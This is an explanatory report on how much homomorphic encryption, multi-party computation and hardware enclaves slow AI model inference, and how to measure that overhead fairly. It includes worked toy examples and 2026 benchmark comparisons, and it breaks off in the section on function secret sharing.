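# How the computational overhead of cryptographic safeguards affects whether AI developers adopt them

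## What the safeguards protect and how their cost is measured

In artificial intelligence, cryptographic safeguards use encryption, secret sharing or keys held in hardware to limit who can read or alter a model's data or its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The main ways to apply them while a model is running are homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and hardware enclaves. All of them slow the work down, enclaves by a few per cent and homomorphic encryption by a factor in the thousands, and people who build such systems often assume that this overhead decides whether anyone uses them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that when a guarantee of confidentiality halves a machine's output, operators have to choose between the two and most give up confidentiality, but they offer no data for this.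 Testing the claim requires knowing what each safeguard protects and having a measure of overhead that does not depend on who does the measuring.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, sorts data into three states: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. The Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) states that stored and transmitted data are now commonly encrypted, and calls data in use "the new frontier".

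The gap exists because a language model answers a prompt through a long series of matrix multiplications, which ordinary hardware cannot perform on encrypted values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore concludes that inference, the running of a trained model to get an answer, requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights. The server decrypts each prompt on arrival, and all of this data stays readable in its memory until the answer is sent. Asad and Grunseid list who or what could read it during that time: the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers), another tenant, or someone with physical access to the machine.

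### Who wants protection from whom

The simplest case is a user who wants to hide a prompt from the provider, such as a hospital that sends patient notes to a hosted chatbot. "The provider" is usually more than one organisation. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and its *Security Model* lists the parties that could read a request in a conventional deployment: the infrastructure provider, the software that loads and runs the model, the model's supplier and Cohere itself.

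A developer may also want to hide its weights from the cloud company whose machines it rents, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a scheme from the research institute RAND that grades the security of model weights in five levels. For the top two levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states, RAND strongly recommends enclaves where they are available.

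Data owners may also want to learn something together without showing each other their records. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials in which 13 banks each trained a fraud-detection model locally and shared what the model had learned. Google Cloud, a partner in the project, describes a coordinating server that runs inside an enclave. The joint model was twice as effective at spotting known fraud as models trained at a single institution. The ten million transactions were all artificial, so the trials did not test whether banks would expose real customer data to such a system.

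### What each safeguard asks the user to trust

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The user encrypts the prompt, the server adds and multiplies the ciphertexts (the data in encrypted form), and only the user has the key to decrypt the result. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows computations of any depth, and CKKS, the scheme most used for neural networks, does approximate arithmetic on packed vectors of numbers. Its security depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve the ring learning with errors problem, which amounts to recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a little random noise. If that assumption holds, a server that has only the ciphertexts cannot infer their contents, as *HE-Guardrail* (2026) explains. The model's weights usually stay unencrypted on the server, so the encryption protects the user's prompt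 but not a developer's weights on a rented machine.

Multi-party computation (MPC) splits the work among parties who each hold only random-looking shares of the data. To hide the number 7 with arithmetic that wraps around at 100, one party might hold 52 and the other 55. Neither share reveals anything on its own, but together they make 107, which wraps to 7. The parties can add hidden numbers by each adding their own shares, but to multiply them they must exchange messages. The user trusts the parties not to collude, since two that pool their shares can read everything. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, note that independence is hard to guarantee when the servers are in one place, perhaps under one company's control. They therefore treat long-distance links, where MPC runs slowest, as the realistic setting.

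An enclave is a hardware-isolated, memory-encrypted environment that the machine's operator cannot read. The processor works on unencrypted data inside it, so the slowdown is small. Before sending anything, the user can check an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software the enclave is running. The user has to trust that the chip maker's design has no exploitable hole and that the signing keys have not leaked.

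None of these assumptions is simply stronger than the others. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) concede that enclaves lack the formal guarantees of encrypted computation, but note that enclaves protect against tampering, which homomorphic encryption alone does not. Most designers of encrypted systems assume that no one will tamper with the computation. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems that run transformers (the design behind today's language models) under encryption, and counted 55 designed for parties that may snoop but will follow the protocol. Even a system that encrypts both prompt and weights can leak the length of the prompt or the number of tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes).

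### Slowdown, overhead and the baseline

The basic measure is the slowdown,

s = T_protected / T_plain,

where T_protected is the running time with the safeguard and T_plain the running time of the same model without it, on stated hardware and at a stated batch size. That unprotected run is the plaintext baseline. Overhead is the extra cost, s − 1, so a slowdown of 1.04 is an overhead of 4%.

Slowdown can be measured by latency, which is how long one request takes, or by throughput, which is how much work a machine finishes per second. For throughput the ratio is inverted, so s is the unprotected rate divided by the protected one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports 1,459 tokens per second outside an enclave and 1,239 inside, and describes this as a drop of 17.7%. That figure is the overhead, because it divides the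 difference by the protected rate. Throughput fell by 15%. Percentage falls barely distinguish between large slowdowns, since a system 1,000 times slower loses 99.9% of its throughput and one 10,000 times slower loses 99.99%.

The method with lower latency can have lower throughput, because machines can process requests in batches. Huang and colleagues tested BERT-Base, a small language model, over a medium-speed, long-distance link. A single request took 187 seconds with the more common type of MPC and an estimated 149 with homomorphic encryption, which makes homomorphic encryption the better choice when waiting time matters most. But MPC can spread its network delays over a batch of 128 requests, and it then completed more than twenty times as many requests per second as homomorphic encryption, which filled the graphics processor's memory with a single request.

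An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose an encrypted chatbot, running on a graphics processor (GPU), takes 1,000 seconds to answer one request, and can pack 100 requests into the same 1,000 seconds. The unprotected model takes 10 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU) and 0.1 seconds on the GPU, which can also answer 100 requests together in that 0.1 seconds. The slowdown per request is then any of these:

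| | Plain, CPU, one request (10 s) | Plain, GPU, one request (0.1 s) | Plain, GPU, batch of 100 (0.001 s each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, one request (1,000 s) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Encrypted, batch of 100 (10 s each) | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

In this example, encryption adds a 10,000-fold overhead when both systems run on a GPU and both process requests either singly or in batches. Using a CPU for the unencrypted baseline lowers the apparent overhead to 100-fold, while comparing a single encrypted request with a full unencrypted batch raises it to 1,000,000-fold. A dishonest vendor could make the overhead seem to disappear by comparing an encrypted batch with a single unencrypted request on a CPU. These factors are invented, but batching also has a large effect in practice. Das and colleagues estimate that one leading homomorphic system costs about 30 times more per request when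 it serves a single query than when it serves 32 at once.

The choice of baseline also matters for enclaves, though less. Chrapek and colleagues ran a language model in an enclave that wraps a whole virtual machine, the software-defined computer that cloud customers normally rent. The throughput overhead was 5.5–10.7% compared with bare hardware and 3.0–7.0% compared with the same virtual machine with protection off. The lower range is the relevant one for a customer who would have rented a virtual machine anyway.

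### Costs outside the response time

Some protocols do much of their work before a request arrives. In MPC, this preparation is called the offline phase, and the work after the request is called the online phase. Of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' audit, 11 report only online overhead. Whether it is fair to leave out the offline phase depends on traffic. A service with quiet nights can stockpile the single-use keys that one fast kind of MPC consumes, but a busy service runs out of them. When Huang and colleagues modelled this for a small image classifier on a slow link, throughput fell from about 6 queries a second to 0.4 once the stockpile was gone. Preparation uses money and energy whether or not the keys run out.

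A safeguard's financial cost, energy use and memory use do not track its running time either. Huang and colleagues found that, at Amazon's cloud prices, data transfer makes up most of the cost of MPC, so a faster connection reduces running time but does not lower the cost much, and can raise it. Homomorphic encryption sends little data but used the most energy in most of their settings. It also needs a lot of memory, because a ciphertext can be thousands of times larger than the number it encrypts. The largest layer of BERT-Base, a very small model by present standards with 110 million parameters, would have needed an estimated 112 GB on the GPU. A safeguard can therefore be acceptable on one of these measures and prohibitive on another. *Beyond Latency* is unusual in reporting them all on the same hardware.

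### What makes a comparison fair

Asad and Grunseid's method is a good model for measuring overhead. They ran each workload twice on the same host, disks and GPUs, changing only the protection setting and restarting in between. The restart is important. An early run without such controls showed a 16% overhead on a workload where the true figure was 2%.

Comparisons also need to control for load. When Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests in progress on a mid-sized model, the first token took 20.8 seconds to appear inside the enclave, about seven times as long as the 2.9 seconds outside. At 40 and 50 requests, the difference was 9.7%. The protected machine reached capacity at a slightly lower load, so at 32 requests it had a queue and the unprotected machine did not. With a smaller model under light load, the first token appeared sooner inside the enclave than outside.

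Research on encrypted computation mostly falls short of this standard. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems for agreement on eight points, including the workload, the trust assumptions, the treatment of offline work and the network. Only one pair agreed on all eight, because one team had deliberately rebuilt the other's system. The test is strict, and another 92 pairs failed only because information was missing, but the remaining 1,798 conflicted on at least one point. The audit also found no headline speedup that came from better cryptography alone. Better protocols contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside a change in the model, the hardware or the accounting. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) reports a system 4.51 times faster than a predecessor on the same model, input, encryption settings and GPU. This comparison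 is well controlled, but it does not give the slowdown against plaintext, which a developer would need to decide whether to encrypt at all.

The most important change to check for is a change to the model itself. Homomorphic encryption offers only addition and multiplication, so designers must replace or approximate the other functions a language model uses, such as the softmax that turns scores into proportions. Some approximate the function with a polynomial and keep the weights, which seems to do little harm. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 CKKS systems, reports that accuracy stays high for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Others substitute functions that need less computation, retrain or prune the model, or encrypt only part of the prompt. The survey found that only 20% of the implementations it covered run a standard, unmodified model with the whole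 prompt encrypted. For the rest, a low running time may describe a different and perhaps worse product, so the slowdown is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

With those cautions, the rough magnitudes in 2026 are these:

| Safeguard | What the user trusts | Rough slowdown | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chip maker | 1.01 to 1.1 when well configured (Asad and Grunseid; Chrapek and colleagues) | Software settings, traffic between chips |
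| Homomorphic encryption | A mathematical assumption | About 10,000 (Al Badawi and colleagues) | Model size, batch size, changes to the model |
| Multi-party computation | Parties who do not collude | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 for a large model (Das and colleagues, projected) | Network distance and bandwidth, batch size, offline work |

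## Homomorphic encryption: how it works and what it costs

Homomorphic encryption slows a language model by a factor in the thousands for several reasons that compound. An encrypted number takes up hundreds of times more memory than a plain one. The server can do little with encrypted numbers except add, multiply and shift them, so it must build every other step of the model out of those operations. After a dozen or so multiplications in a row, it must stop to refresh the ciphertext.

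### From a prompt to a ciphertext

First, the user's computer splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts those lists. Most recent systems use Llama-3-8B as their test case. This open model from Meta has 8 billion parameters and represents each token as 4,096 numbers.

CKKS first multiplies each number by a scaling factor and rounds it to a whole number. It then hides the result with a random value, the user's secret key and a little noise. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, define the ciphertext of a message m as a pair (a, b) with

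b = −a·k + m + e (mod Q).

Here k is the secret key, a is a fresh random value and e is the noise. "Mod Q" means the arithmetic wraps around at a large number Q, the modulus. Anyone who has k can compute a·k + b, which cancels the random part and leaves m + e.

A toy version uses single numbers. Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000,000, the scaling factor is 100 and the key is 7. To encrypt 1.5, the user's computer writes it as 150, draws the random value 654,321 and adds noise of 2, which gives b = 419,905. To decrypt, it computes 7 × 654,321 + 419,905 = 5,000,152, which wraps around to 152 and stands for 1.52. The noise has changed the last digit, which is why CKKS results are always approximate. Real systems use scaling factors in the trillions or higher, so the error is far smaller. They also replace each value with a polynomial that typically has 65,536 coefficients, so that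 nobody can guess the key.

The server can add two ciphertexts by adding their parts. If a second ciphertext holds 2.0 with noise of −1, the sum decrypts to 152 + 199 = 351, or 3.51.

Multiplication is harder because the product of the two decryption formulas, (a·k + b)(a′·k + b′), contains a term with k squared, so the result no longer has the form of an ordinary ciphertext. The server restores that form by key switching. It extends the ciphertext to a larger modulus, combines it with an evaluation key that the user supplied in advance, and converts the result back (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *TurboFHE*). Key switching takes much longer than the multiplication itself.

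Multiplying two messages also multiplies their scaling factors. In the toy example, 152 × 199 = 30,248, which stands for 3.02 at a scale of 10,000. To return to a scale of 100, the server divides the whole ciphertext by 100. This step, called rescaling, also shrinks the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000. A further multiplication by 2.0 would produce 302 × 200 = 60,400, which wraps around at 10,000, giving the wrong answer, 400. The toy ciphertext therefore had room for one multiplication. A ciphertext's level is the number of successive multiplications it still has room for.

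### Matrix products need rotations

A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients has 32,768 slots, each of which can hold one number. Filling these slots is called packing. Every addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once, which is efficient when many numbers need the same treatment. But a matrix product has to combine numbers from different slots, and the server can't pick out a single slot. It can only rotate the whole ciphertext, which moves the contents of every slot by the same number of places.

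To multiply a matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, t) by an encrypted vector (x, y), the server first multiplies the vector slot by slot by the main diagonal, (p, t), and gets (px, ty). It then rotates the original vector to (y, x), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (q, r), and gets (qy, rx). Adding the two results gives the product, (px + qy, rx + ty).

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 such diagonals, so this method needs 4,095 rotations. Each rotation changes the key that opens the ciphertext, and the server must then change it back with a key switch. A standard shortcut rotates the vector by 0 to 63 places, multiplies those 64 versions by the diagonals, adds the products in 64 groups, and rotates each group's total by a multiple of 64. This takes only 126 rotations. It works because the server holds the weights unencrypted and can shift the diagonals beforehand to compensate.

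The shortcut is less effective when the vector does not fill the ciphertext. This is usually the case when a model writes its answer, because it processes one token at a time and a vector of 4,096 numbers fills only an eighth of the slots. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Cachemir* that if the server pads the rest with zeros, it needs 375 rotations for one matrix product. Their system instead fills the ciphertext with eight interleaved copies of the vector and multiplies each copy by different diagonals, which takes 52 rotations. On a CPU, this cut the time for one product from 6.03 to 0.61 seconds for a ciphertext with one level left. With 13 levels left, the same product took 4.31 seconds, about seven times as long, because a ciphertext with more levels is larger. Designers therefore try to schedule the big matrix products for when few levels remain.

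Another option is to use a different encryption scheme. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) uses a recent one that can multiply matrices directly, without the diagonal method. The scheme's ciphertexts and keys are so large that a straightforward GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small language models, and most of their work went into avoiding that.

Preparing the weights can take the server longer than rotations. Before the server can multiply a ciphertext by a diagonal of weights, it has to convert the diagonal into a polynomial. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* describes Themis, a system whose developers first tried a packing method designed by other researchers for the much smaller BERT-Base. With that method, preparing the weights in one layer of Llama-3-8B took 28.0 of the 44.1 seconds the server spent on matrix products, while rotations took 6.2. The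 developers then rearranged the data so that the server could reuse each prepared diagonal for several ciphertexts, which cut preparation from 30.3 seconds to 1.1 in the layer they tested.

### Softmax, GELU and normalisation become polynomials

Besides softmax, a transformer applies GELU (or SiLU, its close relative in Llama) and normalisation between its matrix products. GELU and SiLU damp negative values, and normalisation keeps numbers in a steady range. All three kinds of function involve exponentials, divisions or square roots, so the server has to replace them with polynomials.

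A more accurate polynomial has a higher degree, and a higher degree uses up more levels. Reaching x⁶⁴ from x takes six successive squarings, so a polynomial of degree 64 needs at least six levels. For a function of limited smoothness, the Themis paper gives this bound for a degree d that is high enough:

d ≥ h · (C/τ)^(1/r),

where τ is the largest error the designer will accept, h is half the width of the range of inputs, and C and r depend on how smooth the function is. The degree rises as the permitted error shrinks, and it rises in proportion to the range.

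The Themis paper measures how much time looser error limits save. Raising the limit for SiLU from 1/4,096 to about 1/50 cut the average polynomial degree across the model's 32 layers from 64 to 23 and the levels used from 199 to 155. The time for SiLU in one layer fell from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds, but the time for the block containing it fell only from 4.30 to 3.98 seconds, because matrix products take most of the time there. Loosening the limits for the other functions too did not make the model's text predictions worse. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.79 with either set of limits, against 12.67 for the original model. This test used only about 1,000 tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption. The paper leaves the encrypted model's perplexity blank.

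Softmax is the hardest of these functions, because its scores can spread over a wide range and the exponential is difficult to approximate there. A common solution is to divide all the scores by a power of two, approximate the exponential on the resulting narrow range, and then undo the division step by step with the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

If the proportions for the halved scores are 0.6 and 0.4, squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31, the proportions for the original scores. Each round of squaring and dividing needs another polynomial for the division. In Themis, most layers of Llama-3-8B needed two rounds, and the last layer needed five.

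Versions of softmax that use fewer levels can fail on larger models. Yu and colleagues compared designs with 16, 20 and 43 levels on Llama-3-8B, and only the 43-level design was accurate. The 20-level design had a typical error greater than 1, which makes it useless for a function whose results all lie between 0 and 1. For SiLU, however, a 7-level design was almost as accurate as a 10-level one and far more accurate than a 14-level one. Extra levels improve accuracy only if the polynomial suits the range of inputs.

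Narrowing that range is the other way to save levels. A few numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest, and the polynomials have to cover them too. Park and colleagues spread out these outliers by rotating the model's internal vectors (a different operation from rotating slots). This can turn (0, 0, 0, 10) into (5, −5, −5, 5), which has the same length but half the maximum. They also put a few fixed tokens before the prompt to absorb some of the extreme values. Neither change requires retraining the model.

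Some systems avoid steps altogether. Softmax code normally starts by finding the largest score, which takes a long series of comparisons under encryption. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with a statistical estimate and also avoids some divisions in normalisation, which removed up to 46% of the refreshing steps. It ran 1.4 times faster than earlier systems on BERT-Tiny, a miniature language model, but lost up to 1.5% in accuracy.

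All these approximations rely on inputs staying within an expected range. Outside it, a polynomial can produce enormous values, and the server cannot detect this. Themis measures the range on sample text and widens it by a fifth for safety, but the paper concedes that this is no guarantee. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists robustness to unusual or hostile inputs among the open problems.

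### Bootstrapping

A single pass through Llama-3-8B needs far more successive multiplications than any practical ciphertext can support. When a ciphertext can't support any more, the server has to restore its modulus to the original size, a step called bootstrapping.

The toy example shows why this is difficult. After the multiplication, the modulus was 10,000 and the message was 302. The decryption formula might give 40,302, which wraps around to 302. If the server simply declared the modulus to be 1,000,000 again, 40,302 would no longer wrap around and the user would read the wrong number. The server has to subtract the 40,000, which it cannot see, so it uses a polynomial that imitates taking the remainder after division by 10,000.

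Evaluating that polynomial also uses up levels. In Cachemir, bootstrapping takes 15 levels: four to rearrange the numbers, eight for the remainder and three to put the numbers back. This leaves 13 levels for the model's own work before the next bootstrapping, so more than half of a ciphertext's levels go into refreshing it.

Jayashankar and colleagues count 5,890 bootstrappings when Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt. Each takes 14.5 milliseconds on one B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU. At that speed, bootstrapping would account for about 85 of the 241 seconds the whole run took.

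Bootstrapping's share of the running time varies widely with the task. In Cachemir, which processes one token at a time, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer. In Themis, which processes 128 tokens together and so has much larger matrix products, it takes 2.3 of 11.1 seconds. *MOAI* (2026) reports that, for Llama-3-8B, the matrix products in one part of each layer took 18.2 seconds and each bootstrapping took just over one second. Faster bootstrapping alone would therefore not make encrypted models practical.

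### How much larger the data becomes

The size of a ciphertext follows from these requirements. Room for many multiplications calls for a long modulus, and a long modulus is only secure with a polynomial of very high degree. Yu and colleagues use 2¹⁶ = 65,536 coefficients and a modulus of 1,763 bits. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, so its full size is

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits ≈ 29 MB.

At its largest, the ciphertext takes up 29 MB and holds 32,768 numbers, which would take up 64 KB as ordinary 16-bit values. The ciphertext is therefore about 440 times larger. Using 1,763 bits in place of 16 accounts for a factor of 110, which doubles because there are two polynomials and doubles again because each slot takes up two coefficients. The ciphertext shrinks as it loses levels.

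Moving this data between chips also takes time. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, calculate that sending 1,024 tokens from one GPU to another means transferring about 2 MB if the data is unencrypted and 1.3 GB if it is encrypted.

The weights grow even more, although they aren't encrypted. Llama-3-8B's weights normally take about 16 GB, but Jayashankar and colleagues found that they would take 112 TB in the form that the encrypted computation uses, partly because packing methods store many copies of the same values. They reduced the total to 982 GB by storing each repeated value once. That is still too much for one GPU, so their software loads each layer's weights shortly before it needs them. This memory management cut the run time from 3,334 seconds to 275. Much of the slowdown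 in earlier systems was therefore a software problem that better engineering could fix.

The evaluation keys for key switching usually take 10 to 50 GB. Each user has their own set, which their computer has to upload to the server before the first request. At 100 megabits per second, uploading 20 GB takes almost half an hour. A provider with many users would have to store a set for each user and load the right one for every request. Per-request timings don't include this storage and loading.

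### How fast encrypted models run in 2026

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer token by token. Most researchers have timed only the first stage. The table gives results for both stages, and for BERT-Base, which classifies text but doesn't generate it.

| System and source | Task | Hardware | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 1 H100 / 8 H100s | 94.5 s / 25.3 s | Measured |
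| TurboFHE, You and colleagues | Same | 1 RTX PRO 6000 / 8 | 85.3 s / 21.6 s | Measured |
| Cerium, Jayashankar and colleagues | Same | 1 B200 / 8 B200s | 241 s / 43 s | Measured |
| Themis, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* | Same | 1 H100 | 366 s | Measured |
| Cachemir, Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B writes one token (64 tokens in the prompt, 512 in total) | 1 A100 | 97 s | Estimated by adding up separately timed parts |
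| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B reads 4,096 tokens, the last 128 of them encrypted | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per token written | Measured |
| TurboFHE, You and colleagues | BERT-Base, one input | 1 RTX 5090 | 17.8 s | Measured |
| Terrazzo, Shokri and Tsoutsos | BERT-Base, 256 inputs together | 1 RTX 5090 | 7.04 s per input | Measured, averaged over the batch |

TurboFHE is almost four times as fast as Themis on the same GPU, with the same model and prompt length. Most of its lead over Cerium comes from its mathematical method. Its main test used a reimplementation of a later version of Park and colleagues' method. When TurboFHE's software ran Cerium's method instead, a layer took 10.6 seconds on one H100, the same as in Cerium. The faster method does not seem to sacrifice accuracy, since the decrypted result had a relative error of 0.035%.

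Using more GPUs shortens the wait but raises the cost per request. Eight RTX PRO 6000 cards finish a request about four times as fast as one card, so the request uses about twice as much GPU time. A provider with a queue of requests would do better to run a separate request on each card.

Batching reduces the time per input but lengthens the wait for results. On an RTX 5090, Terrazzo needs 7.04 seconds per input, but the full batch of 256 takes half an hour. Its throughput is two and a half times that of TurboFHE with single inputs, if the inputs are equally long. On an older A100, TurboFHE is faster, at 24.6 seconds per input against Terrazzo's 30.0. Inputs that share a ciphertext must also use the same key. This works for a hospital with 256 records to classify, but a chatbot provider cannot batch questions from 256 strangers this way.

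### The slowdown against an unencrypted model

Jayashankar and colleagues also timed their models, including the small image classifier ResNet-20, without encryption. Dividing the encrypted time by the unencrypted time gives the slowdown on a single B200 GPU, and the CPU times show how much the slowdown depends on the baseline.

| Model | Encrypted, GPU | Plain, GPU | Slowdown | Plain, CPU | Slowdown against CPU |
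|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | 230 | 0.005 s | 90 |
| BERT-Base | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | 5,700 | 0.5 s | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 241 s | 0.02 s | 12,000 | 1.5 s | 160 |

The slowdown seems to rise steeply with model size mostly because the unencrypted baseline gains more from a GPU when the model is large. Without encryption, Llama-3-8B runs 75 times faster on the GPU than on a CPU, while ResNet-20 runs only 2.5 times faster because it is too small to make good use of a GPU. The slowdown measured on a small model is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown on a large one. The figure for Llama-3-8B is also imprecise. Its unencrypted time is rounded to 0.02 seconds, so the slowdown could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 16,000 times.

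This agrees with the broadest review so far. Al Badawi and colleagues found that the 20 CKKS systems they reviewed took roughly four orders of magnitude longer to run on encrypted data than on plain data, and they call this the main barrier to practical use. Only a fifth of the implementations met the review's standard of an unmodified model and a fully encrypted prompt. A system like Park and colleagues' does not meet it because most of the prompt stays readable.

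The survey's four authors all work at Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate how slow it is, which makes their finding on speed more credible. Their more favourable conclusion, that large models remain accurate, needs independent evidence, and Yu and colleagues provide some. When they replaced the original functions with polynomials, Llama-3-8B scored 71.6% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, compared with 71.3% for the original model, and predicted text equally well.

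The survey dates from May and June 2026, and the gap has narrowed since. TurboFHE, from November, takes 94.5 seconds on an H100, where Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for the plain model. That is about 3,000 times slower, but the figure combines two teams' measurements and compares single requests. The gap per request would be wider for a busy provider, which would process many plain requests at once.

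### Which uses can tolerate the delay

Homomorphic encryption is least suited to conversation. At Cachemir's estimated 97 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. In slides for the 2026 FHE.org conference, Park and colleagues report a much faster version of their system, which produces the first token after 15 seconds and then one token per second on eight RTX 5090 cards. Even so, the same answer would take about five minutes and occupy all eight cards. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that encrypted inference remains impractical for many applications that people use directly.

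Homomorphic encryption is more promising for tasks that produce a short result and don't need it immediately. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest estimating a patient's disease risk from genetic data, checking bank transactions for money laundering, scanning a company's source code for vulnerabilities, and searching a client's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In each case the data is sensitive and a delay of under a minute hardly matters. The paper reports no trials of these uses.

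The legal example also shows that homomorphic encryption can be too slow for large volumes of data, even when users can wait for each result. If a firm had 100,000 documents of 128 tokens (about 100 words) each, eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, each working on its own document, would need 12 days to process them all with TurboFHE. Most legal documents are longer, and the computation needed for some of the model's steps grows with the square of the length. A hospital that assesses a few dozen patients a day would not have this problem. The best candidates are therefore tasks that involve few pieces of data, each of them valuable.

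Park and colleagues propose encrypting only the sensitive part of a prompt because they regard encrypting everything as impractical. In their example, a user looking for a tea house in Taipei discusses preferences with the chatbot in plain text and encrypts only the last message, which gives a street and a time. The server processes the earlier conversation at normal speed, but it still has to compare each encrypted token with all the plain ones under encryption. The user has to decide in advance what is sensitive and put it at the end. The provider may also be able to guess part of the last message from the rest of the conversation.

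## Multi-party computation: how it works and what it costs

With homomorphic encryption, almost all of the overhead is computation on one server. Multi-party computation (MPC) keeps numbers close to their ordinary size, so each party has far less to compute, but the parties must keep exchanging messages and waiting for replies. Huang and colleagues estimate that two servers need about 5 seconds to classify a 128-token text with BERT-Base over a local network, and about 3 minutes over a link with the same bandwidth but the delay of a long-distance connection.

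### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose again that arithmetic wraps around at 100, and that two parties hold the hidden numbers x = 5 and y = 7 as shares. Party A has 61 and 52, and party B has 44 and 55. To add the numbers, each party adds its own two shares. A gets 113, which wraps to 13, and B gets 99. These are shares of 12, because 13 + 99 = 112, which wraps to 12. Neither party has to send a message, so addition adds almost no overhead. The same is true of multiplying a hidden number by a number that both parties know.

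Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder. The product (61 + 44) × (52 + 55) contains terms such as 61 × 55, which combine a share from A with a share from B, and neither party may show its share to the other. The usual solution uses three extra numbers a, b and c, where c = a·b. Each party holds a share of all three, but neither knows the numbers themselves. Cryptographers call the three numbers a Beaver triple, after Donald Beaver, who published the method in 1991.

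Suppose the triple is a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends the results to the other. Both now know d = x − a = 3 and e = y − b = 3. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 8 + 12 + 6 + 9 = 35.

The parties know d and e and hold shares of a, b and c, so each can compute a share of the answer on its own. They learn nothing about x from seeing that d is 3, because a was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. But if they used the same a to hide another number x′, they could subtract one revealed value from the other and learn x − x′. Every multiplication therefore needs a new triple, which the parties obtain in the offline phase.

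The parties can compute a whole matrix product with only one exchange of messages, because they can prepare a triple of matrices and reveal all the differences together. If the weights are public, they can compute the product without exchanging any messages.

### Why comparisons and softmax cost the most

Matrix products take up most of the time in an unprotected language model. Das and colleagues explain that under MPC, softmax, GELU and normalisation become the slow part because they involve comparisons, exponentials and divisions.

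Even a simple comparison is difficult with shares. A has 61 and B has 44, and they want to know whether the hidden number is below 50. Neither share alone reveals the answer, which depends on the sum and on whether it wraps around. The most common approach converts the number into binary shares. The parties split each bit into two random-looking bits, then add their original shares with a logic circuit that keeps every bit hidden. Each step that multiplies two hidden bits requires an exchange of messages. Each carry depends on the bits below it, so many of these exchanges have to happen one after another.

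Softmax needs many such steps. To find the largest of n scores, the servers compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for about log₂ n stages. They then compute the exponentials and a division. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) found that softmax, GELU, normalisation and the rescaling of numbers took 56% of the online time for BERT-Base in Sigma, a two-server system from 2024. Sigma already uses a faster comparison method than binary shares.

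The time for a request also depends on the network. Ma and colleagues estimate it as

T = T_comp + 2B/W + R·D,

where T_comp is the computing time, B is the amount of data each party sends, W is the bandwidth, R is the number of rounds of messages and D is the round-trip delay. With 1,000 rounds and a delay of 70 milliseconds, the last term is 70 seconds, however fast the processors are.

### Function secret sharing

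Function secret sharing reduces the number of rounds by preparing each comparison in advance. Before the request arrives, a dealer picks a random mask, say r = 70, and gives the two parties shares of it. When the request comes in, the parties add the mask to the hidden number, say x = 5, and reveal the total, 75. The mask shifts the whole range up by 70, wrapping around to 0 after 99, so "Is x below 50?" becomes "Is the total between 70 and 99, or between 0 and 19?"

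The dealer knew the mask, so it could work out this range beforehand. It split the test into two keys, one for each party, and neither key reveals the range by itself. Each party applies its key to 75 and gets a random-looking bit. The bits differ if the answer is yes and match if it is no. After revealing the total, the parties need no further messages for this comparison.

The disadvantage is the size of the keys. As with Beaver triples, reusing a mask would reveal the difference between two hidden numbers, so the dealer must make a new pair of keys for every comparison in every request.

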